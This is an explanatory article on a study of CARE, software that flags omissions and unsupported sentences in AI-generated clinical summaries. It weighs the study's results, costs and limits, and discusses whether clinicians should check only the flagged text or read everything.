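Flagging costs an estimated 3 cents for a visit and 87 cents for the notes from a whole hospital stay, of which 72 cents goes on scoring the importance of each source sentence. Bedi and colleagues suggest preparing the flags before the clinician opens the summary, so nobody has to wait for them.

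### Three clinicians use the flags

Bedi and colleagues also tested whether the flags help reviewers. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 summaries of visits or hospital stays. They highlighted important source content missing from each summary and then edited the summary. The clinicians saw flags in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random, and no flags in the other 38.

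| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise to 79.0% counts every omission that CARE highlighted, even if the clinician ignored it. CARE highlighted 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3% themselves. The clinicians' own detection rose by about 10 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Individual clinicians differed by much more. One found 70% of the omissions without flags and 71% with them, while another found 20% without flags and 33% with them.

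The flags do not seem to have improved the edited summaries. In a GPT-5 check of 70 summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points, with or without flags. Clinicians corrected or removed unsupported sentences at similar rates whether CARE had flagged them (51%) or not (58%). The flags showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no good evidence that more of the missing content reached the final summaries.

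The number of false alarms may be part of the problem. CARE highlighted about 25 source sentences per review, and GPT-5 labeled only 17.7% of them as omissions. It labeled even fewer of the clinicians' own highlights as omissions (15.2%), so its definition of an omission may have been narrower than theirs. The flags also came from an earlier version of CARE, and the current version may perform differently.

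The study had three readers, all of whom had helped write the paper, so it cannot show how other clinicians would respond. One of them rewrote most summaries from scratch and therefore relied less on the flags.

### Reading the flags or reading everything

The strongest reason to let software choose what people read is that full checking takes so long. The clinicians who labelled statements for VeriFact spent 1,618 hours on about 40,000 labels, or 2.4 minutes per label. At that rate, checking the 30 claims in the summary with the breathing-tube error would take 73 minutes, far longer than most clinicians could spend. Labelling for research is probably slower than everyday checking, but this is direct evidence that checking a summary against a hospital record is slow.

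Software is much faster than people, at least at related tasks. According to *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, a model scored the quality of clinical summaries in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about 10 minutes.

Full human review also misses errors. In the CARE study, clinicians without flags spent over 11 minutes on each document and still missed half of the omissions. A fair evaluation of flagging software therefore compares the errors it misses with those that human reviewers miss.

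But someone who reads only the flagged text will miss every error that the software misses. Even with the calibrated threshold, 12.2% of the visit notes contained an unsupported sentence that the software did not flag. A clinician who writes 20 similar notes a day and checks only the flagged sentences would sign two or three notes a day that contain such a sentence. In the CARE study, clinicians found 22.3% of the omissions on their own, and someone who read only the highlighted source sentences would have missed them.

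Two checks by similar models may also miss the same errors. In the visit notes, GPT-5 approved 19 sentences that clinicians had marked as unsupported, and GPT-5-mini gave 7 of them a perfect support score. A hospital could reduce this risk by having clinicians label the calibration documents, which Bedi and colleagues recommend.

Flags may also make people read unflagged text less carefully. In the CSIRO experiment, people who saw only a model's explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers. An unflagged sentence comes with no explanation, but a busy reader may still take the lack of a flag as approval. None of these studies measured whether this happens.

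How much checking to delegate to software should depend on the length of the text. A clinician can quickly read all of a visit note, regardless of the flags. The transcript takes longer to read, and the clinician remembers some of it, so a short list of possible omissions could be useful. Nobody is likely to read all of a long emergency chart. Reviewers already read only a selection of it, usually found by searching or scrolling, so software would help if it selected passages better than they do.

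Developers can also use flags for quality control. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes expert review as too slow and expensive for the repeated checks they need while improving a summarisation system. A detector that misses most omissions could still show that a new version leaves out more than the old one, if it misses the same share in both. It would be much less useful for deciding whether one patient's note is complete.

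For an individual note, flags seem most useful as a second check after the clinician's own. In the CARE study, clinicians without flags found 50.4% of the omissions and CARE alone found 56.7%. If their misses were unrelated, together they would find

1 − (1 − 0.504) × (1 − 0.567) ≈ 78.5%

which is almost exactly the 79.0% in the reviews with flags. Most of that benefit disappears if clinicians stop searching for themselves. An interface could prevent this by hiding the highlights until the clinician has finished a first reading, but the CARE study did not test that design.
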